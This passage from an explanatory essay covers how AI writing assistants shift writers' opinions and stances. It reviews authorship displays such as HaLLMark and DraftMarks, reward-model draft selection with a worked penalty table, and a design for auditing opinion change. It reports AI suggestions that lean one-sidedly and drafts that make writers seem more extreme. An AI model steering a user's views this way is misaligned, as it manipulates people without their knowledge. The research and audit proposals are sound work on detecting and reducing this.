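An assistant can also leave the ideas to the writer by asking questions. In the comparison by Umarova and colleagues, students with a Socratic assistant brought in new ideas faster than students with autocomplete. But questions can be biased too. "Who would benefit from a quieter street?" and "Who would find it harder to reach their home?" contain no claims, but each leads Nadia to look for reasons on one side. She would come up with those arguments herself, so they wouldn't appear in a log of accepted text.

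### Showing writers what the AI contributed

Authorship displays show which words came from the model. The best-known prototype is HaLLMark. In *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023), Hoque and colleagues asked 13 creative writers to spend 20 minutes on each of two short stories, with GPT-4 available for both. For only one of the stories, the editor highlighted the AI's text, showed its share of the draft in a pie chart and kept a timeline of the writer's requests.

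On average, 13.7% of the text came from the AI without the display and 3.5% with it. The writers asked the AI for new content about equally often in both cases (5.7 and 6.3 requests), so they didn't avoid using it. They were more comfortable publishing the story under their own name with the display, rating their comfort 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 without it. One writer felt reassured to learn that 90% or 95% of the story was their own, more than they had thought.

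The 3.5% excludes AI text that writers had reworded, so the drop in AI text is less impressive than it looks. One participant said the highlighting "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". If Nadia rewords the suggestion about cycling until the highlight disappears, her letter will contain less AI text but make the same argument. HaLLMark lets writers label passages as influenced by the AI, and they did so for another 3% of the text, but they can only label influence they notice.

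The researchers also asked all 13 writers to read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing beforehand, which gave the writers a reason to keep the AI's share low. People writing an ordinary email might ignore the pie chart. Because the participants were writing fiction, the study did not measure opinions.

The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* shows where words came from only while the writer is deciding whether to accept them. The paper proposes adding a live meter of the AI's share of the text, faint permanent marks on AI passages, and a history that separates the writer's edits from accepted suggestions. Permanent marks could help writers who forget where an idea came from, since Nadia could check a week later whether she or the AI first mentioned cycling.

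In *DraftMarks*, Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026) designed a record of this kind for readers, based on the traces people leave on paper. Masking tape covers text the AI generated and looks torn or crumpled where the writer changed the text. Smudges mark passages where the AI altered the tone, eraser crumbs stand for the writer's requests, and faint glue residue shows where the writer removed a suggestion.

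The researchers showed an early version to seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers to find out what readers need. Teachers were the most interested, because they could use the marks to see where a student was struggling. Reviewers mostly thought the marks meant extra work. But one said "I care about AI in the idea phase" and not about AI in the wording, a distinction that matters for opinions too. General readers said the marks affected how much they trusted a text and whether they wanted to read it.

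The glue residue is the most promising feature for tracing influence, since people can be affected by a suggestion they reject. But *DraftMarks* records what the AI offered and what the writer did with it, not which side the suggestions favoured. To protect Nadia's opinion, a display would need to show her that eleven of the twelve suggestions she received favoured closure, and none of these tools does that.

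Displays can also hurt writers' standing with their readers. Some of the HaLLMark participants feared that readers would scrutinize their work or reduce it to a percentage. That fear is reasonable, since *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) cites research in which readers often reacted negatively when they learned that a writer had used AI. A private display would avoid this problem and would be enough for writers to check their own text.

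### Choosing the draft that best matches the writer

Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in the model's text, whereas changes to the interface leave that bias in place and try to help people deal with it. Their experiment, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, targeted the tendency of AI drafts to make writers seem more extreme, because writers particularly disliked it. The AI based every draft on the writer's bullet points, the method that had produced the strongest effect of this kind in the main study.

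For the simplest remedy, the researchers added 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining that AI assistance makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should not distort the writer's stance. Drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale without this instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, most of the distortion remained.

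The second remedy used reward models, which are programs trained on people's ratings to predict how people would rate new text. The researchers trained two on the ratings from the main study. One predicts the stance readers will see in an AI draft, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other uses the writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would have seen in a paragraph the writer had composed alone. That stance has to be predicted because people who ask for a draft usually haven't written their own version.

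When a writer submitted bullet points, the system worked in four steps:

1. The AI wrote two sets of five candidate drafts.
2. The first reward model predicted the stance of each draft.
3. The second predicted the stance of the writer's own, unwritten paragraph.
4. The system selected the draft with the lowest penalty.

The penalty depends on how much further from the neutral midpoint of 50 the draft is than the writer's own text:

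δ = |stance of draft − 50| − |stance of writer's own text − 50|

If δ is positive, the draft seems more extreme than the writer, and the penalty is 0.688 × δ. If δ is negative, the draft seems more moderate, and the penalty is 0.448 × |δ|. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change.

Suppose Nadia's bullet points lead to a predicted stance of 62, which is 12 points from the midpoint, and the AI writes three drafts:

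| Draft | Predicted stance | Distance from 50 | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The street must close" | 80 | 30 | +18 | 12.4 |
| B: "Closure would be a clear improvement" | 68 | 18 | +6 | 4.1 |
| C: "Closure may be worth trying" | 54 | 4 | −8 | 3.6 |

The system picks draft C. Draft B is closer to Nadia's 62, but it errs towards the extreme, which counts for more.

A draft with a stance of 38 is also 12 points from the midpoint, so the formula would give it no penalty even though it opposes closure. This is unlikely to happen often, because the AI writes from Nadia's own reasons. But a tool meant to prevent posts from switching sides, as some did in the Twitter tests, would have to compare the draft's stance directly with the user's.

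Selection reduced the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4, a good result given how rough the predictions were. On texts outside their training data, the reward models were wrong by an average of 6.2 points for drafts and 9.3 for bullet points. These errors largely cancel out over hundreds of drafts, but any one writer may still get an unfaithful version.

Writers liked the selected drafts less, preferring the AI's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without any intervention. The boost to qualities that writers valued also shrank, by 27% for clarity and apparent confidence and by 17% for apparent knowledge.

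These losses were larger for traits that correlated more closely with extremity in readers' ratings. Röttger and colleagues think this explains why fewer writers preferred the AI's version. That is plausible, though they didn't vary clarity and extremity separately. Asking a model for five drafts at once may also produce weaker writing than asking for one.

The experiment measured how readers saw the writers, so it doesn't show whether a more faithful draft also shifts the writers' own opinions less.

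### Speed, polish and the meaning of neutral

Almost every change makes the tool slower, plainer or more demanding to use. In the study by Qin and colleagues, people who started without the AI took an average of 711 seconds, compared with 575 for those who had it from the start. This gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 30 people and individuals varied widely, but doing more of the work probably does take longer. In the contamination task, people with only 10 minutes and late access to the chatbot wrote the weakest essays, and 38% of them used it little or not at all.

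Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to make less distorting assistants unless someone finds a way around the trade-off. A user can see that a draft is less polished but not that it is more faithful. Still, participants preferred the more faithful draft in nearly half of the cases in their experiment, so some users might choose such a setting if a company offered it, and a law firm or newspaper might require it.

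It is also hard to decide what an unbiased suggestion would be. Selecting among drafts avoids this problem by aiming to match the writer's own stance, but that doesn't work for writers who are undecided.

Offering equal numbers of suggestions for each side can be unfair when one side has better arguments, and it would pull a committed writer towards the middle. Refusing to take sides can also do harm. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the neutral essays of heavy AI users fail to convey what people actually think. Leaving out politics altogether would still leave choices that could influence the writer, such as whether a suggestion for Nadia's letter mentions noise or parking.

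### Measuring the effect on users

A company or regulator could audit a product by comparing people's views before and after they write with it, rather than by defining neutral text. The companies' bias tests grade a model's answers and involve no users.

The persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues offers a template for a control, although it tested readers rather than people writing with AI. Besides four political paragraphs, each person read one about something irrelevant, such as coral reefs or lighthouses, and rated a proposition before and after it. The difference between those two ratings shows how much people's answers change merely because they are asked twice.

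For a writing tool, the auditors could proceed as follows:

1. They ask volunteers for their views on several issues, mixed with unrelated questions, a few weeks in advance.
2. They randomly assign each volunteer to write with the product as sold, or with its suggestions turned off.
3. They ask for the same views after the writing, and again a month later.
4. They report the average shift on each issue, and whether people moved towards or away from the middle of the scale.
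5. They repeat the test whenever the company replaces the model.

Ordinary products probably have small effects, so audits would need many people. An audit needs roughly 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d = 0.2, about as large as in the social media experiment, and about 1,570 per group for d = 0.1. Adjusting for the earlier answers reduces the number needed, because they account for much of the variation between people. If they correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, about 800 people per group would be enough to detect d = 0.1. Having each volunteer write about several issues could reduce the number further.

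If an audit finds no shift, the product may still have an effect, though probably one smaller than the study could detect. If an audit does find a shift, the product isn't necessarily at fault. If Nadia changes her mind because she learns from a suggestion that ambulances could still use the closed street, the tool has helped her. Auditors would have to look at the suggestions as well as the survey answers to tell whether people had learned something true or had only seen one side.
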